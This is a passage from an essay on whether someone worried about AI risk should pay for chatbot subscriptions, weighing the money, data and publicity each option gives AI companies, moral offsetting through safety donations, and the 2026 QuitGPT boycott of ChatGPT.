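| Dickens's inputs, high | 36 | 20% | $10bn | $66bn | $1.09 |
| 2026 inputs, same offset cost | 22 | 5.3% | $3.6bn | $200bn | $0.02 |
| 2026 inputs, offset cost rises with spending | 22 | 5.3% | $10.8bn | $200bn | $0.06 |

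The lower figure in the third row may just be a side effect of how the model works. If the industry triples its spending and the cost of cancelling the harm stays the same, each dollar automatically does a third of the damage. A larger industry probably takes more effort to make safe. The fourth row allows for that, and comes to about $15 a year for a $20 monthly subscription.

The model is simpler when the multiple (valuation divided by revenue) and the next input (new capital divided by valuation) describe the same company in the same year. The valuation cancels, leaving new capital per dollar of revenue. In the 2026 figures for Anthropic's IPO, this was about $1.17. This is an average, so one more dollar of revenue would not necessarily bring in another $1.17 of capital.

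The model also leaves out the fee. This hardly mattered when Dickens wrote, because serving customers used up most of what they paid. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar after serving costs, marketing and partner fees, which it could spend directly. Adding this to the $1.17 raises the last row of the table from 6 cents to about 10.

Someone might dispute whether a subscription does harm at all, as well as how much. Dickens mentions the view that helping Anthropic get ahead might be good because it is the least unsafe of the companies, but he tentatively doubts this. He also considered whether a fee might do good by funding alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. He rejected that argument, reasoning that more revenue speeds up development and gives no strong reason to expect more spending on alignment.

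### Would investors have paid anyway?

A commenter on LessWrong makes a much simpler argument that could invalidate the whole calculation. The big AI companies are not short of funding, the commenter argues, so a $20 subscription doesn't change how much they can spend. If OpenAI needed another billion dollars, it would sell a billion dollars' worth of shares. The subscription might slightly raise the price of those shares, but that would benefit the existing shareholders, whose ownership would shrink a little less.

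Shareholders call this shrinking "dilution." To raise $79.4 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a company has to sell 5.3% of itself. At $2 trillion, it has to sell only 4%, so the existing owners keep a larger share.

Something close to this happened to Anthropic. The news report *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* says that in late October, after the company disclosed some of its finances, some investors were valuing it at about $1.5 trillion, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier. The difference is about two billion times what the analyst pays in a year. Anthropic still held the largest IPO on record, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* reports that investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer.

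Anthropic had not used up its earlier funding either. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that it had $112.4 billion in cash on June 30, equal to 80% of everything it had raised since its founding, and another $19.3 billion in short-term investments. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic put off training a powerful new model because of security concerns, so at least one delay had nothing to do with money.

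Anthropic's shortage of chips also supports the argument in one way. The company told investors that customers want more computing than it can supply, so if the analyst cancels, her capacity may go to a waiting customer who may pay more than she did.

But even a company with plenty of money can respond to revenue. Anthropic was short of chips partly because of the price it wanted to pay. In the third quarter it secured $5 billion of computing capacity through short-term deals, which cost significantly more than long-term ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. Growing sales make such prices easier to justify.

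The spending commitments are a bigger problem for the argument. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* reports that Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments on September 30, and $70 billion of commitments due within twelve months. The company can pay those without her subscription. But its commitments total $895 billion, and even with the IPO money it has about $211 billion. The remaining $684 billion will have to come from customers, or from investors and lenders who expect customers to repay them.

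Customers already pay for more of the development than the huge funding rounds suggest. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Anthropic has spent very little of what investors gave it. The published figures imply that by the end of June 2026 it had spent about $9 billion of their money, while customers had paid it about $21 billion since the start of 2023. Computing alone cost twice as much as Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025, but only 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026.

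This doesn't refute the argument about funding. If a student pays her rent from her wages and leaves a cheque from her parents uncashed, her wages paid the rent, but she could have paid it without them. Similarly, Anthropic could have spent more of its investors' money. The figures do undermine the idea that subscription money passes to shareholders without reaching the work. The fee helps pay for development even if, for now, investors would have made up the difference.

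Higher share prices also help AI companies hire, because they pay staff partly in shares and can offer an engineer fewer of them when each is worth more. So even if a subscription only reduced dilution, it would still make hiring slightly cheaper.

Some of her fee seems to become extra capability spending, though much less than all of it in a year when the company holds $132 billion. Nobody outside the company can say whether the fraction is a half or a fiftieth. It is probably higher for spending planned for 2029 than for spending next spring.

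### Ten lives for a hundred-millionth

Another LessWrong discussion began with a complaint that people who fear an AI catastrophe often promote AI's uses. One participant defended the complaint with a calculation. If there is a one-in-eight chance that AI kills all eight billion people, the expected death toll is one billion. Someone who contributes a hundred-millionth of AI development would then be responsible for ten of those deaths.

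He then converted this into money. Total investment in AI was under $2 trillion at the time, so a hundred-millionth of it is at most $20,000, and contributing $2,000 would be about as bad as killing a stranger. At that rate, the analyst's $240 a year is about as bad as killing one stranger every eight years or so. If this is even roughly right, saving an hour on a briefing doesn't justify the subscription.

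The person he was arguing with replied that the effects aren't linear, because an AI company that takes your investment raises less from other investors. It ends up with slightly more money than it would have had, on slightly better terms and with less effort, so the risk goes up by much less than your share of the total. The first participant thought this was backwards, because investors follow one another and a purchase encourages them by increasing the demand they expect.

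Both effects are real, and which is larger probably depends on the company and the year. A strong quarter of sales may persuade some nervous investors to stay, but a company hardly needs to attract more investors when they have already ordered seven times the shares on offer.

The word "linear" covers two complaints, and only the first clearly helps the analyst. First, her dollar may displace someone else's instead of adding a dollar to development, which would directly reduce her effect. Second, an extra dollar of development may not add a proportional share of risk, but whether that makes her effect smaller depends on how spending, time and risk are related.

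Suppose, with invented numbers, that doubling the industry's annual spending of $200 billion would bring a dangerous system forward by one year. Each further year would cost twice as much as the one before, so the relation isn't linear. If all of her $240 became extra spending for a year, it would bring the system forward by about a twentieth of a second. Suppose also that each year sooner raises the risk that the system kills everyone by a tenth of a percentage point, because it leaves less time for safety work. Her fee then causes about 0.014 expected deaths, roughly a ninth of the linear estimate. If each year sooner adds a whole percentage point instead, the figure is 0.14, slightly more than the linear estimate.

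So denying linearity does not eliminate the harm. Displacement can reduce the estimate more. If only a tenth of her fee becomes extra spending, the 0.014 falls to about 0.0014, which is like a one-in-700 chance of killing someone each year. Many people would still hesitate to take up a hobby with that risk.

But the same stakes apply to whatever good she does with the tool. Under these invented assumptions, if using Claude improves her briefings enough to delay the dangerous system by a tenth of a second a year, she does more good than harm. She could never observe either effect. When eight billion lives are at stake, a very small change in either direction has a large expected value, and people can easily count only the changes that favour the conclusion they already prefer.

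### Thresholds and slack

The first participant was in effect assigning each contributor an average share of the whole. Philosophers have for years used mostly the example of chickens to argue about when that is legitimate.

In "Do I Make a Difference?" (2011), Shelly Kagan, a moral philosopher at Yale, answers the inefficacy objection by calculating expected value. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens each time he sells 25. Most purchases change nothing, but every 25th triggers a new order. A customer who doesn't know where the count stands has a 1-in-25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to be raised and killed, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is that one more is raised and killed.

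An AI company might work the same way with larger numbers, ordering another $10 billion of computing whenever its annual revenue passes a multiple of $10 billion. The analyst's $240 almost certainly makes no difference, but it has about a 1-in-42-million chance of carrying revenue past the next multiple and triggering a $10 billion order. Multiplying that chance by the size of the order gives an expected $240 of computing.

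In a 2019 article on the inefficacy objection, Mark Budolfson argues that this reasoning often fails because a customer usually isn't equally likely to be at every point in the cycle. He gives the example of a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and gets rid of the rest. He would print more if sales passed 18,000. A purchase could therefore trigger a larger print run, but the chance that yours will is close to zero, far lower than the average would suggest. Budolfson thinks meat supply chains contain a lot of similar slack, through waste and reserve stock at each stage.

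Slack greatly reduces the analyst's expected effect on the imaginary AI company. Suppose its managers forecast revenue of $95 billion, with a typical error of $1 billion in either direction, and change their orders only if revenue falls below $90 billion or passes $100 billion. Each threshold is then five typical errors away. If the errors follow a bell curve, the analyst's chance of tipping revenue across either threshold is about one in 1.4 trillion, and her expected effect falls from $240 of computing to less than a cent.

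Real AI companies are not much like this one, because they can't be so confident about their revenue. Anthropic's revenue rose by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third. Digitec calculates that the next four quarters would bring in $200 billion if the 47% growth continued. If growth stopped, they would bring in about $68 billion. With a range that wide, nobody can be sure that the next threshold is too far away to reach. Anthropic can also adjust its spending in small steps, by renting a little more capacity for a few months. Both facts favour Kagan, whose calculation works best when there are many thresholds or nobody knows where they are.

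Budolfson has a point about the cash. A reserve of $132 billion provides enough slack that a small fall in revenue need not change next year's plans.

Unlike meat, however, money doesn't spoil. If a shop orders one chicken too many, the bird goes bad and the effect of its going unsold may end there. A dollar that Anthropic doesn't spend this year can still buy chips in 2028, so a cash reserve mostly delays the effect of a subscription rather than absorbing it for good, as slack in a supply chain can. The delay still matters to someone who cares about when dangerous systems arrive, and some of the money may never reach development at all.

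Kagan's approach fits AI finance best for estimating the effect of a subscription, with a discount for money that investors would have supplied anyway. Most of the disagreement is about the size of that discount. It might be large, but Budolfson's argument does not justify rounding the subscriber's effect down to zero.

In "How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference" (2017), Julia Nefsky, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, argues that an act can help to bring about an outcome even if the outcome would have been the same without it. To help, the act must not be superfluous. She holds that it isn't superfluous if, at the time of acting, the outcome might still fail to come about, at least partly because too few people act in this way. Adding a cup of water to a tank for thirsty travellers helps them if the tank might otherwise end up too empty, even though no single cup will change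 how thirsty anyone feels. It doesn't help if the tank is already certain to be full.

Whether the analyst's $20 helps to build a more powerful model therefore depends on which model. Anthropic has enough cash to train the next one whatever its subscribers do, so her fee makes almost no difference to that model. The models planned for the end of the decade depend on the $684 billion that the company does not yet have. They could be delayed if too few customers pay, and her fee is one of the payments that help to prevent this.

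Nefsky developed the view mainly to explain why people have reason to join in doing good, but it applies to harm as well. It also explains a difference that the expected-value calculation misses, because two subscribers may have the same tiny effect on when the next model arrives even though only one of them is paying into a project that needs the money. That difference would matter on Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity, which concerns contribution.

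Nefsky does not say how much a contribution weighs, and a reason not to help may be very weak. To estimate the weight, the analyst has to return to the arithmetic. Reasonable inputs for 2026 put the cost of offsetting her subscription between $5 and $25 a year, with a small chance that the true figure is many times higher. She can probably justify the fee if Claude saves her even a few hours a month on work that matters, but probably not if she keeps the subscription mainly because she never got round to cancelling it.

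## Free accounts, older models and open-weight models

If the analyst cancels her subscription, she can still use a chatbot by opening a free account, sticking to an older model, or running an open-weight model herself. People who worry about AI recommend all three as more ethical ways to use it. These options reduce what she pays, but she supplies other things besides money.

### What a free user supplies

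ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, of whom only about 50 million pay, according to Jacobs in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. The rest brought in no money directly until February 2026, when OpenAI began showing ads to American users of its free plan and of Go, a cheaper paid plan. It has since extended the ads to other countries. OpenAI says in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that the ads pay for free access and help it keep "improving the intelligence and capabilities we offer over time". The analyst objects to the second purpose.

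*OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI expects advertising to be its largest source of revenue by 2030. It lists the price of the Go plan as $8 a month. A Go subscriber pays this fee and also sees ads, so moving down from the $20 plan may reduce her contribution to OpenAI by less than the $12 she saves.

The analyst would probably see fewer ads than most people, because OpenAI does not place them near conversations about politics. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, free users in places with ads can also turn them off, but they then get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation. Claude has no ads, as Anthropic confirmed in July in its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

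According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may also train its models on her ChatGPT conversations unless she opts out, and this improves the models' general capabilities as well as their safety. The rule is the same for free and paid personal accounts, so cancelling her subscription wouldn't opt her out. OpenAI doesn't by default train on data from business customers or from people who use the API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model and pay for each one.

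Anthropic used to train on consumers' chats only if they opted in. In 2025 it reversed the default, so people who object now have to opt out (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). If a user allows training, Anthropic keeps their data for five years.

To opt out in ChatGPT, the analyst would open Settings, then Data controls, and turn off "Improve the model for everyone". This covers new conversations on all her devices, according to OpenAI's *Does the "Improve the model for everyone" setting sync*. In Claude, the equivalent switch is under Settings, then Privacy. Turning it off also keeps her stored chats out of future training, but Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy setting?* says this doesn't remove them from models the company has already trained or begun to train.

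Opting out of training has two exceptions that are easy to miss. Anthropic may still use conversations that its safety filters flag, for instance to train the models that detect misuse. And if she clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes this policy and does not exempt people who have opted out. A rated answer is more useful to a developer than an unrated conversation because it records what a person preferred. Developers use such preferences to shape how a model behaves, so she has good reason not to click either button.

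The simplest precaution at OpenAI may be the temporary chat. OpenAI does not train on these chats while they remain temporary and shows no ads in them, though it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. But she can't reopen one to find last week's draft. Claude has a similar incognito mode.

One writer on the EA Forum urged readers to give up the free version of ChatGPT as well as the paid one, because their data might be worth more to OpenAI than their money. That can't be true for the average user. If a year of one person's conversations were worth $240, 900 million people would supply $216 billion worth of data a year. That is more than eleven times the $19.18 billion OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025, according to audited accounts published in Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Some people's conversations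 are surely worth far more than the average, such as those of a mathematician who corrects the model's proofs, but the analyst's requests to shorten a paragraph are probably worth less.

A free user still adds one to the 900 million users that OpenAI can show investors, though she also slightly lowers the share who pay. A commenter on the EA Forum argued that investors would lose interest if everybody used the free version and nobody subscribed. That argument was stronger before the ads, because a company that sells advertising earns money from a large audience even if nobody subscribes.

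### Can a user slow a company down by costing it money?

A free user also costs the company money, because every answer uses computing power. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) estimates that OpenAI spends about $2.9 billion running its models for 910 million people who don't pay. If that is an annual figure, the average free user costs the company about $3.20 a year, or 27 cents a month.

This figure may be too low. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* estimates that OpenAI spent $4 billion on running its models during the roughly four months in which GPT-5 was its leading model. At that rate, the cost averages about $13 per user per year across 900 million users, but that average includes paying users, who use the models much more. Either amount is small enough that a modest amount of advertising could cover it.

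When GPT-4 was new, a commenter on LessWrong pointed out that many people believed AI companies were selling access below cost, so a heavy user might cost a company more than she paid. By that reasoning, someone who opposes capability development should ask the chatbot as many questions as possible.

The premise is out of date. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of close to $1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so its customers as a whole were covering its costs, including research. Particular customers can still cost the company more than they pay, such as the programmer who gets $2,000 worth of output from a flat-rate plan.

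Even where the premise holds, the effect is tiny. Suppose the analyst cost OpenAI $32 a year, ten times as much as the average free user. If a million people did the same, the total would be $32 million, which OpenAI spent on research and development about every 15 hours in 2025. The company could lower the limits on free accounts long before the tactic became expensive.

The computing that free users take up might matter more than money, since chips are scarce and a company could in principle use the same ones to train a model. But if free users overload the system, other free users are the most likely to lose out, because they would wait longer. If the heavy use lasts, the company includes it in its demand forecast and has a reason to order more chips, which it can also use for training.

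A more general reason to doubt that a free user harms a company is that the company chooses to offer the free plan. OpenAI keeps its free plan because it expects free users to be worth more than they cost, whether as future subscribers, viewers of ads, sources of data or people who tell their friends. The analyst may well be a small net loss if she never upgrades, sees no ads, opts out of training and recommends the product to nobody, but heavy use alone probably doesn't make her one.

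The same goes for the programmer on the flat-rate plan. He is learning to depend on the company's product at work, and he may eventually persuade his employer to buy it. Much of Anthropic's growth in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work, and losing money on a heavy user's plan may be the company's cheapest way to win such customers.

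So if she wants to contribute less, she should use the tool less. She might keep it for work where it makes a difference, as some climate campaigners still fly to conferences but take the train on holiday. Using it less saves her no money on a flat fee, but on the API she pays only for what she uses. If a long answer costs two cents, three a day come to $1.80 a month, and OpenAI doesn't train on API data by default. She would have to set up a program to send the requests, which takes an evening or a friend's help.

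### Last year's model

In July 2025 a LessWrong user who sympathised with PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, worried that using ChatGPT creates demand for new models. In a post titled *Using older AI models as a form of boycott*, the user considered using only superseded models as a compromise, and asked whether this made sense in principle, whether it was possible in practice, and how much computing power an ordinary person would need.

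One person replied with approval, adding that older models run less efficiently and so waste the companies' computing. Older models often do need more calculations for the same job, but many newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which can use more computing than an old model's quick reply. The argument is also a version of the idea that costing a company money slows it down, and it has the same weaknesses.

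The proposal's main problem is that subscription money goes to the company rather than to a particular model. If the analyst pays $20 and uses last year's model, the company can still spend her money on developing next year's. Her choice also doesn't change what data she provides or whether she counts as a user. At most, the company learns from its usage records that one customer didn't want the new version.

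That information could matter if enough people supplied it. Companies hurry to release new models partly because customers switch to whichever company has the best one. If most customers were content with older models, companies would gain less from being first. The information is clearest on the API, where customers choose a model for each request and a company can see how much each model earns.

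But customers who stay with an old model also make training it more profitable. A carmaker can charge more for a new car if the buyer expects to resell it in five years, so people who buy only second-hand cars still support the making of new ones. Likewise, a company can justify spending more on training a model if it expects the model to earn money for three years rather than one. It isn't clear which effect is larger. The proposal would plausibly reduce the pressure to release models quickly but do little to reduce the total amount the industry can afford to spend.

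Boycotting new models this way also depends on the company continuing to offer older ones. Less than three weeks after the post, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed the older models from ChatGPT's menu. After complaints, it brought back one of them, GPT-4o, for paying subscribers, then withdrew it again in February 2026. During those months, anyone boycotting new models this way had to pay OpenAI a monthly fee. They couldn't run GPT-4o on their own computers because OpenAI has not published its weights.

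Another LessWrong user planned to pay nothing until the paid services became too good to do without. If a company needs four generations of models to become hugely successful, and he pays only for the fourth, he has withheld three quarters of the support he might have given. Until then he would use open-weight models if he needed AI at all, and would tell only people who would vote to shut the field down. His silence limits publicity for AI better than any choice of model does. The arithmetic is less convincing because it treats all four generations as equally important, whereas someone who thinks the danger grows with each generation would consider the fourth the worst one to pay for.

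### Running the model yourself

If she runs an open-weight model on her own computer, the developer gets almost no money or data from her. But if she buys a powerful graphics card to do this, her money goes to a chip maker whose main business is supplying AI companies. A $2,400 card costs as much as ten years of subscriptions, so she would do better to use a computer she already owns.

Most people don't own a computer that can run the largest open-weight models, so they pay a hosting company to run one. The model's developer may get nothing from this, but some of the fee can still reach frontier AI companies. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and they and Microsoft sell it computing power. Someone who rents an open-weight model from one of their cloud services is buying from one of Anthropic's backers. A small independent host is better for avoiding this, although it may rent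 its chips from the same firms. The user would also need to check whether the host keeps their conversations.

Publicity is harder to avoid, because developers of open-weight models count downloads and cite them to investors and governments as evidence of success. Many of these developers are trying to build more capable models, and some give away weights to win users from rivals they can't yet beat. If the analyst improves the model and publishes her version, she also contributes labour.

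Someone who mainly fears misuse may object to open-weight models more than to closed ones. A company can cut off a customer who asks for help with a poison, and it can fix a flaw in its safeguards for everyone at once. It can't recall weights that people have already copied, and a skilled user can remove the safeguards from them. The analyst's download doesn't give anyone else access to the weights, but adoption helps persuade developers to release the next set, which may be more dangerous.

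Widespread use of free models also lowers what the closed companies can charge, which would leave them with less to spend on training. It may instead frighten them into moving faster. Both effects are somewhat plausible, but neither gives an individual user much reason for or against using free models.

Choosing an open-weight model means using a somewhat weaker one. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Its estimate a year earlier was about a year, so the figure is not stable, and closed models still led in the autumn of 2026. Models that fit on one consumer graphics card are further behind. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that they matched the best models from six to twelve months earlier.

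The analyst would lose little by using models a year behind the newest, since models from a year ago could already summarise a bill and tidy up a briefing. A programmer would lose much more, because the newest models have improved most on long, complicated tasks. Benchmark scores may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models, which can do well on standard tests but poorly on unusual work.

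### Paying to undo the harm

Suppose the analyst tries all this and decides she still needs the subscription. She could keep it and donate to AI safety in proportion to what she spends, which would be about $17 a month at Dickens's mean estimate of 87 cents per dollar. This kind of moral offsetting is attractive because it lets her keep a useful tool without, on balance, making anyone less safe.

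Offsetting works only if the donation reduces the risk. An EA Forum writer argued that large funders already support the best safety projects, so a small donor's money goes to the ones they passed over, and that the field lacks people more than money. Others replied that this is hard to believe when companies spend so much more on capabilities than anyone spends on safety. Both could be right, because a field can be far too small and still have trouble turning another $17 into useful research. Nobody can measure how much a safety grant lowers the chance of catastrophe, so donors can't compare harm and benefit in the same unit, as people who offset carbon can with tonnes.

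The moral objection is that paying does not make a wrong permissible. Another participant in the discussion compared offsetting to an animal-welfare activist who eats factory-farmed meat because it saves time for the cause, or because he donates enough to spare more animals than he eats. Most people would see something wrong with that. The problem is obvious in more extreme cases, since paying to save two strangers does not entitle anyone to kill a third.

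In "Offsetting and Risk Imposition" (2022), the moral philosophers Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity consider a version of the problem that is closer to hers. With carbon offsets particularly in mind, they ask whether you may impose a risk that would be excessive on its own if you also do something that lowers risk by the same amount. They think this is permissible in some cases but not in others.

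There are cases on both sides. If a man's stove sends smoke into a valley and he installs a filter that removes just as much, his neighbours breathe the same air as before and have little to complain about. If he drives home drunk and pays for a safer crossing in another town, the total risk may be no higher, but he has endangered people on his own road for the benefit of strangers, and a pedestrian he nearly hits can reasonably say that the crossing did nothing for her.

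The analyst's subscription looks more like the stove. The AI catastrophe she fears would threaten everyone, so the people she endangers slightly by paying the company are the same people she protects by donating. That is a good reason to allow offsetting here when we wouldn't allow it for the drunk driver. The reason is weaker if she is worried about misuse, because the harm may fall on one city and the donation may protect another. It is weaker still if the donation only has a chance of working, because the people she endangers then bear the added risk and may get no protection in return.

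Even a donation that removes all the added risk doesn't undo her knowing support for people who are doing wrong, though it might count as making amends. If a customer pays because he wants the company to succeed, a donation doesn't reduce his complicity at all, because he still shares the company's purpose.

Some people would have her give where the money does the most good, rather than let a $20 fee decide how much she donates or to what. If malaria nets would save more lives than safety research, choosing safety research because her harm was of that kind seems to reflect concern for her own record. But she may owe the people she puts at risk something she doesn't owe everyone. If I break your window, I should pay you for it, even if a charity could make better use of the money.

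This dispute matters less for the analyst because she thinks advanced AI is among the greatest dangers people face. Her fee endangers everyone, so she would give to roughly the same causes whether she was repaying a debt or trying to do the most good with her money. The difference is in how much she should give. If she is offsetting her fee, $17 a month is enough, and she would owe nothing if she cancelled the subscription. If she is trying to do good, the amount should depend on what she can afford, and cancelling would leave her with $20 more to give.

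The table compares the options for a light user like her. The costs are rough estimates, and "None" under labour assumes she only uses the tool.

| Option | Money | Data | Publicity | Labour | Cost to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 subscription, usual settings | $240 a year to the company | Conversations and ratings | One more paying user | None | $240 a year |
| Free ChatGPT account, usual settings | Ad revenue, less about $3 a year in computing | Conversations and ratings | One more user | None | Lower limits, ads |
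| Free ChatGPT account, temporary chats only | No ads, so a small loss to the company | None for training | One more user | None | Lower limits, no saved history |
| Paying per request through the API | Perhaps $20 a year | None for training by default | One more customer | None | Perhaps $20 a year, an evening's setting up |
| Older model on the same subscription | $240 a year, as before | As before | Slightly less support for the newest model | None | $240 a year, weaker model that may disappear |
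| Open-weight model on her own computer | None to the developer, some to a chip maker if she buys hardware | None | One more download | None, unless she publishes improvements | Model six to twelve months behind, some setting up |
| Open-weight model through a host | Small fee to the host, some of which may reach frontier companies' backers | Depends on the host | Adds to adoption figures | None, unless she publishes improvements | Small fee, model some months behind |
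| Subscription plus a safety donation | $240 a year to the company, with the harm perhaps cancelled | As for the subscription | As for the subscription | None | About $450 a year |

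## The 2026 boycott of ChatGPT

A chatbot company gains and loses customers every day, so its managers learn nothing from one cancelled subscription. In 2026 several million people, by the organisers' count, joined QuitGPT, a campaign against ChatGPT. The campaign is a good test of what an AI company's customers can achieve together, although most participants wanted something different from what the analyst wants.

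### From a political donation to a Pentagon contract

In January 2026, public records showed that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Donald Trump. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations, was also screening résumés with a tool that ran on an OpenAI model. According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, a loose coalition of activists objected to both and began asking subscribers to cancel in early February. OpenAI had also annoyed users by withdrawing GPT-4o and introducing ads, so some people who cancelled that month probably had reasons unrelated to politics.

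The campaign grew much faster at the end of February. The Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's models. Farrant reports in *'Cancel ChatGPT'* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, at the risk of losing a $200 million contract. Within hours, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement to put OpenAI's models on the Pentagon's classified network. QuitGPT accused him of opening the way to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

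The best-known argument for joining the boycott came from the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman (2026) in *Quit ChatGPT*, a Guardian article of 4 March that the Irish Examiner reprinted as *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*. Bregman thinks the most effective boycotts are narrow and easy. In 1955 the Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, began a 381-day boycott of one city's buses rather than taking on all of segregation at once. People who boycotted Nestlé from 1977, or Bud Light in 2023, only had to buy another brand. In his view, calls to quit Facebook failed because leaving meant giving up family photos and contacts. Cancelling ChatGPT takes ten seconds, and he considers the alternatives at least as good. He also thought OpenAI was unusually vulnerable because it was on course to lose $14 billion that year and investors were watching its subscriber numbers.

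### Pledges, cancellations and deleted apps

The organisers' totals rose quickly, but they didn't always count the same thing.

| When | Organisers' total | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| February | 17,000 | People who pledged that they had cancelled or would cancel |
| Later in February | 700,000 | Pledges to cancel |
| Around 1 March | 1.5 million | People who had cancelled, signed up or shared a message |
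| Early March | 2.5 million | Signatures |
| By May | 4.5 million | People who had joined through social media or the petition |

TechRadar found the first total difficult to verify, and Dagens could not verify the second in *'GoodbyeGPT' campaign claims 700,000 users are abandoning ChatGPT*. The last comes from the introduction to *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with the organisers, which credits them with getting over four million people to cancel subscriptions. The organisers themselves estimate that they directly caused over 200,000 cancellations, about one for every 22 people who joined.

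That estimate is possible. About one in 18 ChatGPT users pays, so if the people who joined the campaign were typical users, around 250,000 of them had a subscription to cancel. For the estimate to be right, four in five of those subscribers would have had to cancel because of the campaign.

The organisers also say the cancellations took $1.5 billion off OpenAI's market value. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so there was no public share price from which to measure the loss. At $20 a month, 200,000 subscriptions bring in $48 million a year, and $1.5 billion is about 31 times that. The organisers probably multiplied the lost revenue by a ratio of company value to revenue.

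Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports independent estimates from Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use, that US deletions of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on Saturday 28 February from the day before. The organisers give a figure of almost 600%. Neither percentage shows how many people left, and deleting the app does not cancel a subscription.

US downloads fell by 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday, but they had risen by 14% on the Friday, so Sunday's downloads were only about 6% below Thursday's (1.14 × 0.87 × 0.95 ≈ 0.94). The number of Americans using the app each day also fell by 13% on the Saturday, but Lee puts it only 2% below the previous week. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3% on the Monday.

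*How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, a newsletter article by Alberto, estimates how much revenue OpenAI would lose in a much larger exodus. If ten million people left and one in twenty had been paying, OpenAI would lose 500,000 subscriptions. At $20 a month, that is $120 million a year, or 0.4% of the roughly $30 billion OpenAI hoped to take in during 2026. (The article says 0.33%, which seems to be a slip.) Using the organisers' figure of 200,000 cancellations, the loss is $48 million a year, less than OpenAI spent on research and development on an average day in 2025.

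Later figures show no obvious effect. In August The Business Times reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year. Jacobs's user numbers are the same as those Alberto used in March, but these numbers are rounded, so a loss of 200,000 subscribers out of 50 million would not be visible. ChatGPT's share of the US market for chatbot apps fell from 69% to 45%, but that was in the year before the boycott began.

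### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI amended its agreement within days. On 2 March, it updated *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) to announce new wording that rules out using its tools for domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance based on personal data bought from commercial sellers. The Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

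Critics doubted this settled much. The clause published in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) forbids "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws". Both phrases leave room for argument, since some surveillance of Americans happens as a by-product of watching foreigners and some is lawful. The Intercept (2026) thought the company's muddled messages that week raised more questions about how far it would go to please the government.

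QuitGPT had demanded that OpenAI's executives stop giving money to Trump and to the technology industry's political funds, and that the company refuse to let anyone use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. The amendment partly met the demand about surveillance. In late September, activists were still pressing OpenAI to end its contracts with the military and ICE, according to KALW's *'CloseAI'* (2026).

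It is uncertain how much the boycott contributed to the amendment. Altman conceded that the original deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was reworking an agreement it had rushed. The Decoder attributes the change both to users who moved to Claude and to OpenAI employees who publicly questioned the deal. TechRadar quotes a different explanation from Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, who said it had become clear over the weekend that the first version left legitimate questions unanswered about new ways AI might enable legal surveillance.

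OpenAI can hardly have changed the wording because of lost revenue. It announced the change two days after uninstalls jumped, and someone who cancels a monthly subscription has usually already paid for the rest of the month. Bregman's article can't have been a cause either, because it came out two days after the announcement. If customers influenced OpenAI that weekend, it was by leaving publicly while journalists and the company's own staff were watching.

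### How a boycott can do what one customer cannot

If the analyst had cancelled her ChatGPT subscription alone in January, OpenAI could not have known that she objected to anything, because people also cancel when they are short of money or prefer another product. When thousands cancel in one weekend and give the same reason, managers know what the complaint is.

Acting together also helps with slack. Budolfson's T-shirt maker can ignore a few lost sales, and so can a company with plenty of cash, but losing a large enough group is like losing one very large customer. However, to cut annual revenue of $30 billion by a tenth, 12.5 million people, a quarter of everyone who pays for ChatGPT, would have to give up $20-a-month subscriptions.

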